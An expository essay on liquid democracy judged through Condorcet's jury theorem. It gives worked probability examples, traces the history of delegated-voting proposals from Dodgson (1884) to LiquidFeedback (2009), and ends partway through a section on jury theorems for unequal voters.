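# Liquid democracy and Condorcet's jury theorem: how delegated voting came to be judged by its accuracy

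## Condorcet's theorem of 1785 and the idea of a delegated vote

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person either votes on a question directly or delegates the vote to someone else, who may delegate it further. Various people proposed versions of it between 1884 and 2009. One argument for it is that people who know little about a question can pass their votes to people who know more, so the group should decide better. That conclusion is sometimes false. The method for checking it comes from probability theory and goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet asked how likely a majority is to be right.

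### How a delegated vote works

Suppose the five members of a sailing club have to decide whether their old boat is safe to take out. Under direct voting, each member casts one vote and the majority wins. Under liquid democracy, Ana, who knows nothing about hulls, delegates her vote to Ben. Ben would rather trust Chloe, so he delegates both his vote and Ana's to her. Eve delegates to Dev. Chloe and Dev vote directly.

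Researchers draw these delegations as a delegation graph, with an arrow from each delegating voter to the person chosen: Ana → Ben → Chloe, and separately Eve → Dev. Chloe and Dev, who have no outgoing arrows, are the casting voters (papers also call them "sinks" or "gurus"). A casting voter's weight is the number of votes he or she carries, including his or her own, so Chloe has weight 3 and Dev has weight 2. The weights add up to five because nobody's vote disappears. If Chloe delegated back to Ana, the arrows would form a loop and nobody would cast those three votes, so a working system needs some rule about loops.

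The delegation is transitive because Ben can pass on a vote he received. In proxy voting, a delegate cannot pass votes on, so Ana would have to pick someone who was going to vote in person.

Now suppose Chloe thinks the boat is unsafe, while each of the other four would call it safe if deciding on their own. Direct voting gives "safe" by four votes to one. The delegated vote gives "unsafe" by three to two, so Chloe in effect decides alone. Whether this is better than direct voting depends on what one wants from a vote.

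### Votes that have a correct answer

On a procedural view, a good voting system treats the members fairly, for instance by giving them equal influence. Chloe's weight of 3 looks suspicious by that standard, although Ana and Ben chose to give her their votes. On an epistemic view, a good voting system tends to find the right answer, and whether an answer is right depends on the facts, such as whether the boat will float, rather than on the vote. If Chloe is a shipwright, the delegated vote was probably better by this second standard.

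The epistemic view only makes sense for decisions that can be correct or incorrect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), these include collective beliefs, which are correct if they are true, and actions whose correctness depends on some fact. For example, whether a court is correct to convict depends on what the defendant did. A scientific panel's forecast can also be correct or incorrect. The view is much less suited to a group of friends choosing between two ice cream flavours.

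People disagree about whether political questions have correct answers. The economist Duncan Black rejected the idea of an independent standard of correctness for elections in 1958, and other critics have said that political choices concern values or preferences and that there is often no truth to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* (2020), reply that much depends on how the question is worded. If British voters are asked whether they "prefer" to remain in the European Union, they report a preference. If they are asked whether membership is better for the United Kingdom, they make a judgement, which could be mistaken. The 2016 referendum asked whether the country "should" remain or leave, and whether that question has a correct answer depends on how one reads "should" and on one's views about the nature of ethics. The philosopher Hawthorne, in *Voting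 in Search of the Public Good*, is more confident that, at least in some cases, the purpose of a ballot is to identify which policy would best promote the public good.

There is also a halfway position, in which each voter judges a different fact, namely which option is better for him or her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes results in which the majority then tends to find the option that is better for most people, even though nobody was looking for it. That option may still be wrong overall if the minority stands to lose a great deal. Delegation would be harder to justify here than in the sailing club, because a good delegate would have to know what is good for Ana, which is a different skill from knowing about hulls.

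From here on, the question being voted on has two options, exactly one of which is correct. A voter's competence is the probability that they pick the correct option when they vote personally.

### The theorem

Condorcet (1743–1794) was a mathematician, economist and permanent secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, and later a politician of the Revolution. His 1785 book, *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*, applies probability theory to decisions made by vote. Scholars usually call it the *Essai*, from its French title. According to a Mathematical Association of America page, its purpose was to give individuals sufficient assurance that the decisions of groups such as juries and electorates are correct. This assurance matters most to people who have to obey a decision they took no part in.

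In *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* (2008), Urken calls the *Essai* one of the least-read and most poorly understood classics of voting theory. It has 304 pages of mostly mathematical argument and a 191-page introduction, the Preliminary Discourse, which Condorcet wrote to interest readers who would not follow the mathematics. The mathematical part works through eleven hypothetical situations, using *v* for the probability that a voter decides correctly and *e* for the probability that he decides incorrectly. Many people know Condorcet for a different discovery, that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Urken, following the historian Keith Baker, reports that such cycles interested Condorcet only to the extent that they stopped a group from reaching the correct choice.

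Later authors put the central result into modern form, and it now goes by the name of Condorcet's jury theorem. It has three premises:

- There are two options, one of them correct, and the majority wins.
- Every voter has the same competence *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.
- The voters are independent, meaning that one voter's being right or wrong tells nothing about whether another is right.

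It follows that as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is correct increases and tends to 1.

In other words, each voter is a coin with a slight bias towards the truth, and a vote is a way of tossing many such coins at once. With three voters of competence 0.6, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Together that makes 0.648, already better than any one of them alone. The same calculation for other cases gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

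| Voters | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.683 |
| 101 | 0.021 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.979 |

The column for 0.51 starts slowly, but it gets there too. With 10,001 such voters the majority is right about 98 times in 100.

The second conclusion has a short proof from the law of large numbers, which states that the average of many independent trials settles down to its expected value. Let $n$ be the number of voters. The expected share of correct votes is $p$. Because the voters are independent, the variance of that share (its typical squared distance from $p$) is $p(1-p)/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The majority fails to be correct only if the share drops to one half or lower, so it has to miss its expected value by at least $p-\tfrac12$.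 Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity strays far from its average, then gives

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

Everything on the right is fixed except $n$, which is in the denominator, so the probability of a wrong majority goes to zero as $n$ grows. For competence 0.6 the bound is 24/$n$. This bound is crude but sufficient for the proof. At 101 voters it guarantees only an error rate below 0.24, while the true rate is 0.021.

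The first conclusion, that each enlargement helps, takes a little more work. Add two voters to an odd group. They can change the outcome only if the old group was split by a single vote. Either the correct side led by one and both newcomers are wrong, so a right decision becomes a wrong one, or the correct side trailed by one and both newcomers are right, so a wrong decision becomes a right one. With $n=2k+1$ voters beforehand, subtracting the probability of the harmful case from that of the helpful one leaves

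$$\binom{2k+1}{k}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{k+1}\,(2p-1).$$

The sign of this product depends only on its last factor, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above one half. At competence 0.6, going from three voters to five raises the majority's probability of being correct by 3 × 0.24² × 0.2 ≈ 0.035, from 0.648 to 0.683.

In the same formula, the last factor is negative when $p$ is below one half, so each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. A group of 101 voters with competence 0.4 is almost certain to get the answer wrong. If $p$ is exactly one half, adding voters makes no difference. The theorem therefore supports large groups only where there is some reason to think that the members are better than chance on the question they are deciding.

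The premises are simplified, since real voters differ in competence and people who read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes. Condorcet knew of these problems. Urken's list of the topics in the fourth part of the *Essai* includes voters with different probabilities of being right, members who influence one another's votes, bad faith, and the practice of counting the votes of relatives in an assembly as a single vote.

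### One expert among many

The simplest case of unequal competence shows why delegation is a harder question than it looks. In this case, one voter has competence 0.9 and all the others have 0.6, their votes are still independent, and everyone knows who the expert is.

With five voters, direct voting succeeds in two ways. If the expert is right (probability 0.9), at least two of the other four must be right, which has probability 0.8208. If the expert is wrong (probability 0.1), at least three of the four must be right, which has probability 0.4752. The total is

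0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752 ≈ 0.786.

If the four others all delegate to the expert, the group is right whenever the expert is, which has probability 0.9. The gain from delegation is the probability that delegated voting is correct minus the probability that direct voting is correct, here about 0.114. Two delegations would be enough to produce the same gain, since the expert would then hold three of the five votes and decide the result.

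With 101 voters, the delegated vote is as accurate as before, because one person still decides. Direct voting is now much more accurate, with a 0.982 probability of being right. Delegating to the same expert therefore makes the group's error rate more than five times as high as voting directly, even though each voter is correct in thinking that the expert knows more than they do.

| Voters | Direct voting | Everyone delegates to the expert | Gain |
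|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.786 | 0.900 | +0.114 |
| 11 | 0.814 | 0.900 | +0.086 |
| 31 | 0.895 | 0.900 | +0.005 |
| 33 | 0.901 | 0.900 | −0.001 |
| 101 | 0.982 | 0.900 | −0.082 |

Direct voting becomes more accurate than the expert between 31 and 33 voters. With more voters, the loss from delegating grows towards 0.1, because the accuracy of direct voting approaches 1 while the expert's stays at 0.9.

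Delegation helps the group by moving votes towards competence, but hurts it by reducing the number of separate judgements that go into the decision. The individual voter sees only the benefit. Ana compares her own 0.6 with the expert's 0.9 and sensibly hands over her vote. For the group, the comparison that matters is between the expert's 0.9 and the majority's 0.982, which no voter can make by looking at their own competence.

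Delegation can still improve a large group's decisions if only a few votes go to the same person. Suppose that four of the hundred ordinary voters delegate to the expert, who then has weight 5 alongside 96 people with one vote each. The probability of a correct decision rises to about 0.987, slightly better than with direct voting. If ten people delegate, it falls to about 0.977, which is slightly worse. With 101 voters, then, delegation stops helping somewhere between four and ten delegations.

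### Condorcet's doubts about large assemblies

In 1785 Condorcet was wary of mass voting. In the Preliminary Discourse he observed that a very numerous assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people, and that on many subjects its members will probably combine much ignorance with many prejudices. On those subjects each voter's probability of being right will be below one half, so a larger assembly is more dangerous. He concluded that it could be dangerous to give a democratic constitution to an unenlightened people.

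One premise of the theorem is that *p* stays fixed as the group grows. Condorcet worried that *p* falls as *n* rises, because a small body can consist of the best informed people and a large one has to include everybody else. A larger body can therefore be less accurate even when every member's competence is still above one half. Five voters with competence 0.6 reach a correct majority with probability 0.683. If enlarging the body to 101 lowers competence to 0.51, that probability drops to 0.580.

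The mathematician Laplace had a similar concern. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* he wrote that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right when the assembly knows little about the subject, when the question depends on delicate considerations, or when the truth contradicts established prejudices. He also doubted that anyone could calculate such probabilities for real assemblies, because passions and private interests so often influence the voting.

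Competence can fall with group size for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a body can grow too large for useful discussion, and that members of a big anonymous group may feel less responsible and make less effort. Competence can also rise with size, since a very small group may have too few people for a good discussion. The theorem does not determine how fast competence changes with size, which is an empirical question.

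The *Essai* gives no single answer to the question of who should decide. Urken reports that Condorcet says repeatedly that the competence of the decision makers matters more than any other structural factor in voting. Condorcet accepts that a single enlightened leader can sometimes decide as well as a group of wise leaders, or better. He also favours commissions, which he knew from the Academy of Sciences, as a way to draw on enlightened opinion.

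Urken's account, again drawing on Baker, includes a test for when an individual should submit to a collective decision. Submitting is rational only if the individual's competence is lower than the probability that the community is right. Whether the expert in the last example should defer therefore depends on the size of the group. Among five voters, a person with competence 0.9 has no reason under this test to defer to a majority that is right with probability 0.786. Among 101 voters, the expert should defer to the majority, rather than everyone deferring to the expert.

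In 1784, before the Revolution, Condorcet argued in a note to an edition of Voltaire's works that democracy could suit large states if citizens elected deputies instead of legislating themselves. He thought that several layers of representative assemblies would make it workable even in the largest empires. Electing deputies is a kind of delegation, and with several layers of assemblies it becomes delegation in more than one step. But in 1789 he still wanted to tie the right to vote to property, and he thought that having very knowledgeable men make the decisions mattered far more than the form of the constitution.

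He changed his mind about much of this. Lukes and Urbinati, in their *Editors' Introduction* to a translation of his last work, trace his path from monarchist to republican to resolute democrat, and describe the constitution he largely drafted for the revolutionary Convention as the first European document of a representative democracy. The Jacobins set it aside in favor of their own, and Condorcet died in a prison cell after months in hiding. He had also drawn up a comprehensive plan for state education. If the problem was ignorance in a large electorate, schooling could raise the voters' competence without taking the decision away from them.

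## Proposals for transferable votes, from Dodgson in 1884 to LiquidFeedback in 2009

Schooling makes voters more competent, while delegation moves their votes to other people. Histories of liquid democracy usually begin with an 1884 scheme by Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote the *Alice* books as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson was trying to solve a different problem, the waste of votes in parliamentary elections.

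### Dodgson's surplus votes

In 1884 the British Parliament was giving more men the vote and arguing about how to redraw the constituencies. If each constituency elects one member, a party with slightly more than half of the vote everywhere can take every seat. Dodgson told Lord Salisbury, the Conservative leader, that he only wanted opinions to be held in the same proportions among the members as among the electors, in a letter quoted in McLean's *Voting* (2019). He published his remedy that November in a pamphlet, *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation*.

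Under Dodgson's scheme, each district has several seats and each elector votes for one candidate. In a district with four seats, a candidate with 21 per cent of the vote is sure to get in, because five candidates cannot all have that much. If candidate A gets 35 per cent and candidate B gets 8, A has a surplus of 14 per cent. Reformers of the time favoured the single transferable vote, in which electors rank the candidates and officials use the rankings to pass on surpluses. Dodgson showed that the reformers' rules could defeat a candidate who had enough votes for a seat. He also thought that having to rank five or six names would baffle an ignorant elector. So he proposed that A should decide where the surplus goes. If A gives it to B, B has 22 per cent and gets a seat too.

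Dodgson defended this by arguing that an elector who trusts A enough to send him to Parliament should also trust him with the vote, which becomes A's "absolute property" (quoted in Behrens 2017, *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*).

Dodgson's text does not support the claim, made by some writers, that he invented transitive delegation. In his scheme only candidates can transfer votes, and electors vote for members of Parliament, never on laws. He also describes a single transfer and does not say that a candidate may pass on votes received from another. The phrase "absolute property" might suggest that a candidate could, but when Dodgson put the idea to a newspaper that June, he gave each candidate power over "the votes given for him". Behrens finds no second transfer in the proposal, and neither do Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey of the mathematical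 literature.

Dodgson did not build on Condorcet either. He discovered majority cycles for himself, and McLean is sure that Dodgson had not read the *Essai* when he began writing about voting in 1873. Dodgson's college had no copy, and some pages of the copy in Oxford's main library were still uncut when the economist Duncan Black looked at it in the 1940s.

### Representatives with unequal votes

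In 1912 the Oregon reformer William U'Ren proposed a simpler way to avoid wasting votes. Each member of the legislature would cast as many votes there as he had received at the election. A popular member would use all of his votes, so there would be no surplus to transfer. Citizens still could not vote on bills themselves, and they would have to wait for the next election to change their representative.

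The economist Gordon Tullock went further in 1967, in the last chapter of his book *Toward a Mathematics of Politics*. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) summarises his plan. Every voter picks a representative, whose voting power equals the number of people who picked him, and whose pay and speaking time rise with that number. Voters may instead pick themselves, watch a broadcast of the proceedings and vote "by wire". Tullock thought nobody had proposed this before because it was impractical without computers.

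Tullock was arguing for proportional representation, and Green-Armytage calls his plan proportional representation in its purest form. The plan would have made direct voting an all-or-nothing choice. To vote directly on a water bill, a farmer who cared about nothing else would have had to represent himself on every other issue too. Voters could not delegate by subject or take a vote back at once, and representatives could not pass votes on.

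### Miller's home console and Shubik's six weeks

Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, removed some of these restrictions. James C. Miller was an assistant professor of economics who thanked Tullock for comments on a draft. He predicted that within 20 or 30 years every home would have a console connected to a computer. Families would use it for homework, grocery lists and bills, and he thought they could also use it to vote on legislation. People who did not want to vote on everything could appoint a proxy for as long as they liked, as shareholders do. Miller expected most people to vote personally on major issues and leave the minor ones to someone else.

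Voters could drop a proxy from one hour to the next. Miller thought this might give proxies more freedom to follow their consciences. An ordinary politician has to please supporters in one region, while a proxy who changed his mind could lose some supporters and gather others who agreed with his new position. The rule could also make a proxy timid, because supporters could leave before he had explained himself.

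Grossi and colleagues describe Miller's delegations as issue-specific, which is true in a limited sense. In the passages that Behrens quotes, voters decide issue by issue whether to delegate, but Miller does not mention appointing one proxy for defence and another for schools, or proxies passing votes on. He based his case for the plan on participation. He expected it to satisfy both the New Left, which objected to the "establishment", and conservatives, who objected to the "liberal clique", because it would bypass intermediaries.

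The economist Martin Shubik replied in *On homo politicus and the instant referendum* (1970). By Green-Armytage's account, Shubik also expected a system like Miller's within ten to twenty years, but he worried that it would let people vote too soon. Some people who read and think about politics without belonging to the political elite influence others who vote without much thought, but this takes time. If the public can vote on a question the day it comes up, the less attentive voters will have voted before anyone has talked to them. Shubik's remedy was to hold every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart. In the terms of the jury theorem, he was claiming that competence depends partly on how long people have had to talk, so an electorate that was worse than chance in the first vote could be better than chance by the second.

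Dennis Mueller and colleagues took up the exchange in 1972 and suggested choosing legislators at random from the population. Green-Armytage objects that a lottery gives no advantage to people who are better at recognising good policies, whereas voters can use what they know about candidates to choose representatives. The strength of his objection depends on how well voters can identify those people.

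### Lanphier's stewards

In the 1990s, Rob Lanphier put a proposal for delegated voting online, called "Public Ballot Stewardship". Its copyright notice is dated 1995, which is the only evidence of its date that Behrens could find. Lanphier would have kept secret ballots, with one vote per person and no delegation, for presidential elections and constitutional amendments. For budgets and minor bills he wanted public ballots, in which everyone can see how everyone else voted. In a system with delegation, this lets people look up how a possible delegate has voted before choosing one.

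In the public ballots, each person could vote or name a "steward" to vote for them. They could change stewards at any time, or take the vote back for a single decision and keep the steward for the rest. Lanphier also imagined several congresses, such as one for defence and one for education, with a different steward in each. His proposal has almost everything in the modern system except transitivity. He comes closest to that when he says that a steward might have "trusted advisors" who choose the vote in their specialities, but he does not say that the votes themselves pass to the advisers.

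He saw that the internet of 1995 had no way to verify that each person had only one vote. He assumed that somebody would soon solve this, since online shops and tax offices faced the same problem. Behrens notes that twenty years later this still had not happened.

### Ford and votes that move more than once

The computer scientist Bryan Ford dated his paper 15 May 2002. Ford (2002), in *Delegative Democracy*, wanted to replace systems of representation that somebody imposes from above with one that grows out of trust between people and groups who know each other. Members with little time, interest or knowledge could take a passive role without losing their say. He built the system on six principles:

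- Members choose whether to be ordinary voters or active delegates.
- Becoming a delegate is easy, and nobody has to win an election to do it.
- Delegates exercise power for themselves and for everyone who chose them, so some delegates have more power than others.
- Ordinary voters' choices are private.
- Delegates' decisions are public.
- Delegates can specialise by delegating to one another.

The last principle makes delegation transitive. Electowiki's *Delegable proxy* reports an argument of Ford's that helps explain why he would want this. The US House of Representatives is already too large for every member to study every issue, yet each member has too many constituents to have a real relationship with them. Adding members would ease the second problem but worsen the first. If delegates can pass their votes to one another, no delegate has to follow every issue, so a system can have many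 delegates, each close to a few voters. In Green-Armytage's summary, delegates who do not want to sit on a committee hand their voting power to someone they trust who does.

Behrens thinks Ford may have been the first to add transitive delegation. The claim depends on the date printed on Ford's paper, since the earliest archived copy is from 2005, though an archived link to the paper dates from 2004.

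Ford also sketched three extensions. With "backup choices", a voter names further delegates after the first. With "split delegation", a voter divides the vote among several people. He called the third "restricted and transitive delegation". According to Behrens, later work showed that two of the three can treat participants unequally or produce negative voting weight, where an extra vote in favour of a proposal can cause it to fail. Ford never said how to build any of this, and his section on implementation reads only "Under Construction".

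In the autumn of 2002 Ford published a separate plan for elections, *Single-Winner Delegative Voting* (Ford 2002), which is much closer to Dodgson's. Each candidate publishes a list of acceptable alternatives before the vote. Officials then eliminate the weakest candidate, divide his votes equally among the people on his list who are still in the race, and repeat. In Ford's example, Left gets 32 per cent, Center 33 and Right 35. Right would win an ordinary election, but under Ford's plan Left is eliminated first and his votes go to Center, who wins with 65 per cent. One of Ford's reasons for the plan was that candidates have to pay close attention to one another, so they are often better placed than voters to pick a second choice.

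### Green-Armytage's argument for chains

James Green-Armytage, who later wrote the survey cited above, also made a proposal of his own. In *Direct Democracy by Delegable Proxy*, he dates its earliest version to October 2003, and he circulated fuller ones in 2004 and 2005. Citizens would vote on issues at official polling stations, because he thought the internet was insecure and not everyone had equal access to it. On each issue, they could vote directly or name a proxy, who could name another proxy.

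He gave a reason for allowing the second step. Suppose a trade bill exists in several versions. The ideal proxy has read them all, and most voters do not know anyone like that. But, he wrote, "their proxies and their proxies' proxies might". As a rough illustration, someone who knows 100 people can choose among 100 proxies. If each of those people knows 100 others, with no overlap, a vote can reach 10,000 people in two steps. Real acquaintances overlap a good deal, so the true number would be smaller.

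This argument about competence covers how one vote could reach a well-informed person, but not what happens if most of the votes reach the same expert. That concentration made the 101 voters in the earlier example less accurate as a group. Green-Armytage's chains make such an expert easier to find, which also makes it easier to give her too many votes.

Longer chains of delegation also make loops more likely. One solution is to let voters rank several proxies. If a vote goes all the way round a loop without anybody casting it, it moves to the original voter's second choice.

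### Where the name came from

The first person to use the name "liquid democracy" posted online as "sayke". *Liquid Separation* (Mendoza, 2015) identifies him as John Washington Donoso. In *Liquid Democracy In Context*, an essay from about 2003, sayke dated the name to early 2000 and complained that people had misunderstood it.

He said he had designed a method for answering questions by passing recommendations along a chain. For a question about medical policy, for example, you ask someone you trust how to answer it, and that person may have asked someone else. You can follow the recommendation, ignore it or pass it on, and you can also set your software to follow it automatically. The system then lists the answers in order of popularity. In sayke's view, a proxy takes power away from voters but a recommendation does not, because voters see the answer before giving it.

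The two systems produce different results only if a fair number of people read the recommendations and sometimes reject them. If everyone lets the software follow recommendations automatically, the count is the same as it would be with transitive delegation, including any mistake that spreads from one source. In a 2014 paper, Green-Armytage proposed a similar design, in which the voter copies the proxy's vote onto his own ballot and casts it himself instead of giving the proxy a "blank check".

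Mendoza concludes that sayke never meant his system to make group decisions, but the essay is less clear. Sayke admits that he first described liquid democracy as a voting system "for the sake of convenience", but he also recommends it for shareholder meetings and city councils, which do make decisions. He calls it a means of collaborative decision making for small, secretive teams, with which he hoped to make military hierarchy obsolete. He did not want people to treat it as a quick replacement for government elections.

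By then others were already using the name for delegated votes. In a May blog post, *Liquid Democracy*, Ito (2003) quotes Bayle Shanks's description of a system in which everyone can vote on every issue or give their vote to a proxy, who can give it to another proxy. Shanks suggested giving votes on the space programme to someone with similar political views who knows more about it. This is almost the modern meaning, which Grossi and colleagues say emerged around 2009. Their date fits the name's spread in politics better than its first use in this sense.

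Many others were proposing similar systems in these years. In a passage that MEDLab reproduces, Ford says that from about 2002 the internet "exploded with reinventions", including "Beyond Politics", "Democracy 2.1" and "Structural Deep Democracy". The confusion over names persisted. United Diversity's *Liquid Democracy is NOT Delegative Democracy* (2013) still defended sayke's distinction, and Ford wrote in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018) that the term "liquid democracy" has no precise or standard definition.

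### LiquidFeedback and the Pirate Party

In September 2009 Jan Behrens, Axel Kistner, Andreas Nitsche and Björn Swierczek began writing LiquidFeedback, a free program for developing proposals and voting on them. Behrens recalls that they knew liquid democracy as a vague concept from circles around the German Pirate Party. He says they did not know of Green-Armytage's website when they created the software, nor of Lanphier's proposal when they later wrote a book about it.

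According to the project history on LiquidFeedback's website, the interface came out in November 2009, and the party's Berlin branch started using it in January 2010 to prepare for a party conference. Members later used it to recommend resolutions to the branch's executive. The national party began using it in August 2010 to prepare motions for its November conference. The votes were advisory at this stage. Four years later, the Berlin branch changed its statutes so that members could pass binding resolutions through the program.

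*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) explains how delegation works in LiquidFeedback. Members can set a default delegate for everything, a different one for a policy area, and another for a single issue, and the most specific choice applies. If Ana, in the sailing club, has chosen Ben as her default and Chloe for questions about safety, Chloe gets her vote on whether to replace the mast. Ana can recall either delegation at any time. If she votes herself, her delegation is suspended for that vote and resumes automatically afterwards.

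Suspension also resolves loops. Suppose Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Ana. If Chloe votes, her delegation is suspended and the loop becomes a chain that ends with her, so she casts three votes. If Ben then votes too, he casts his own vote and Ana's, which leaves Chloe with one. The three votes are lost only if nobody in the loop votes.

For the same reason, the delegation graph does not show in advance how much weight anyone will have. Grossi and Nitsche illustrate this with a model in which each member votes personally with probability one half. A vote that is $d$ steps away from a member arrives only if its owner and everyone in between stay away, which has probability $(\tfrac12)^d$. A member who does vote can therefore expect to cast

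$$1+\sum_i \left(\tfrac12\right)^{d_i}$$

votes, where the sum includes everyone whose chain of delegations leads to that member and $d_i$ is their distance. With 10,000 people in a single line behind the member, this comes to about 2. With 10,000 people who all delegate to the member directly, it is 5,001. In this model long chains add little to anyone's power, while being the direct choice of many people adds a lot. The result is sensitive to turnout, though. If each member votes personally with probability one tenth, the same long line delivers about 10 votes instead of 2.

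The developers disagreed with Ford about secrecy. Ford wanted ordinary voters' choices to be private, but Behrens rejects secret electronic ballots because voters cannot verify the result for themselves. One of Mendoza's interviewees summed up the problem as "Anonymity, verifiability, digitality: pick two." The Pirate Party tried a compromise in which members took part under nicknames and no single official could tell who was behind one. Martin Haase told Mendoza that this gave only relative anonymity, since anyone could see whom an active nickname delegated to and often guess whose it was.

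### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Direct vote on issues | Choice of delegate by topic | Recall at will | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson, 1884 | No | No | No | No; candidates make one transfer |
| U'Ren, 1912 | No | No | No | No |
| Tullock, 1967 | Yes, as one's own representative on everything | No | No | No |
| Miller, 1969 | Yes | In part; voters choose by issue whether to delegate | Yes | Not mentioned |
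| Lanphier, 1995 | Yes, in public ballots | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned; stewards may have advisers |
| sayke, about 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes; voters can ignore any recommendation | Yes, for recommendations |
| Ford, 2002 | Yes, for active delegates | Yes, among delegates | Not among the six principles | Yes |
| Green-Armytage, 2004–2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiquidFeedback, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

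Nothing that Behrens and Green-Armytage quote or summarise from these proposals uses Condorcet's jury theorem or assigns voters a probability of being right. Green-Armytage's 2005 system does draw on a different part of Condorcet's work. Voters rank the options and the count compares them two at a time, which is how Condorcet wanted to choose among more than two candidates.

Shanks and Green-Armytage argued that delegation would put votes in better-informed hands. Their arguments concern the individual voter, who does better to rely on someone who has read a trade bill than to guess. Neither worked out whether the group would then be right more often than if everyone voted directly. Green-Armytage did not publish a mathematical model with voters who make mistakes until his later paper. That model measures how far a decision falls from what fully informed voters would have wanted, rather than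 the probability that the decision is correct.

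## Jury theorems for unequal, weighted and dependent voters, 1958 to 2017

Most of the mathematics that Shanks and Green-Armytage would have needed already existed when they wrote. Political scientists and economists had developed it for juries and committees, without delegation in mind. Condorcet's theorem in its usual form assumes that voters are equally competent, have equal weight and err independently. After delegation, the people who cast votes may be better informed than those who chose them, some carry many votes, and a delegate's error affects every vote he or she carries.

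According to Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, interest in the accuracy of groups faded after Siméon Denis Poisson's 1837 book on criminal juries, and Condorcet's work on the subject, including his jury theorem, was forgotten until Duncan Black published *The Theory of Committees and Elections* in 1958. Black rejected the theorem's premise that there is a correct answer, and John Rawls doubted in 1971 that votes could be independent enough for the theorem to apply. Brian Barry, writing in 1965, was perhaps the first political theorist of the twentieth century to insist on the theorem's importance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

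### Voters of unequal competence

When voters differ in competence but make their mistakes independently, a small group's majority can be more likely wrong than right even if the average competence is above one half. Voters with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have an average of 0.52. The first is always right, so the majority is right whenever at least one of the others is, which has probability 1 − 0.72² ≈ 0.482. Grofman and colleagues also give an opposite case, in which competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average only 0.48 but the majority is right with probability 0.72² ≈ 0.518.

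If average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as the group grows, however unevenly competence is spread. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved this in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* by finding which distributions of competence make a correct majority most and least likely for a given average.

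Their method also covers an average of exactly one half, where a large group can be right with any probability from about 0.39 to 0.61. To reach the upper end, make just under half of the $n$ voters always wrong and divide the competence equally among the other $(n+1)/2$. Each of these has competence $n/(n+1)$, and all of them must be right for the majority to be right. The probability of that is

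$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{(n+1)/2} \to e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61.$$

In a footnote, Owen and colleagues mention a suggestion that Chebyshev's inequality would also prove the main result, and reply that such a proof would be far from straightforward. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, need only a few lines for it. If voter $i$ has competence $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\left(\sum p_i - n/2\right)^2} \le \frac{1}{4nd^2},$$

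where $d$ is the margin by which average competence exceeds one half. The last step works because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is never more than ¼. With $d$ fixed, the bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

A fixed margin is more than the theorem needs. Berend and Paroush's main result is an exact condition: the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if and only if

$$\left(\bar p_n - \tfrac12\right)\sqrt{n} \to \infty,$$

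where $\bar p_n$ is the average competence of the first $n$ voters. (They assume that some fixed share of the voters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, which any real electorate would satisfy.) The square root is there because luck moves the share of correct votes by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The margin can shrink as the group grows, but it has to shrink more slowly than that.

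It is therefore not enough for every voter to be better than chance. If voter $i$ has competence ½ + 1/(2$i$), the first voter is always right, the second is right with probability 0.75, the third with probability 0.667, and so on towards one half. A majority of three voters is right with probability 0.917, a majority of 101 with probability about 0.70, and a majority of 10,001 with probability about 0.54. Each added voter is better than chance, but the majority becomes less accurate because the weaker voters' votes count as much as the stronger voters'.

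This also shows that Condorcet's other conclusion, that enlarging a group always helps, can fail when competence is unequal. In a less extreme case, three voters of competence 0.9 reach a correct majority with probability 0.972. Adding two voters of competence 0.6 lowers that to 0.943, and it takes more than sixty such voters to get back to 0.972. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) gives a weaker guarantee for groups of any odd size. If all members are better than chance, their majority is more likely to be correct than a member picked at random, though it may be less likely to be correct than the best member.

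### How good a small body must be

If many people delegate to a few, a small body decides in place of a large one. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann asked in 2012, in *Epistemic Aspects of Representative Government*, how much more competent the members of a small body must be to make up for their small number. A result of Grofman's from 1978, which he called the "Dummkopf-Witkopf theorem", gives an approximate answer. Two bodies are about equally accurate if they have the same value of

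$$\frac{n\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

In an electorate of 10,001 people with competence 0.51, the majority is right with probability 0.977. The members of a smaller body need roughly the following competence to match it.

| Size of the smaller body | Competence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.77 |
| 101 | 0.60 |
| 1,001 | 0.53 |

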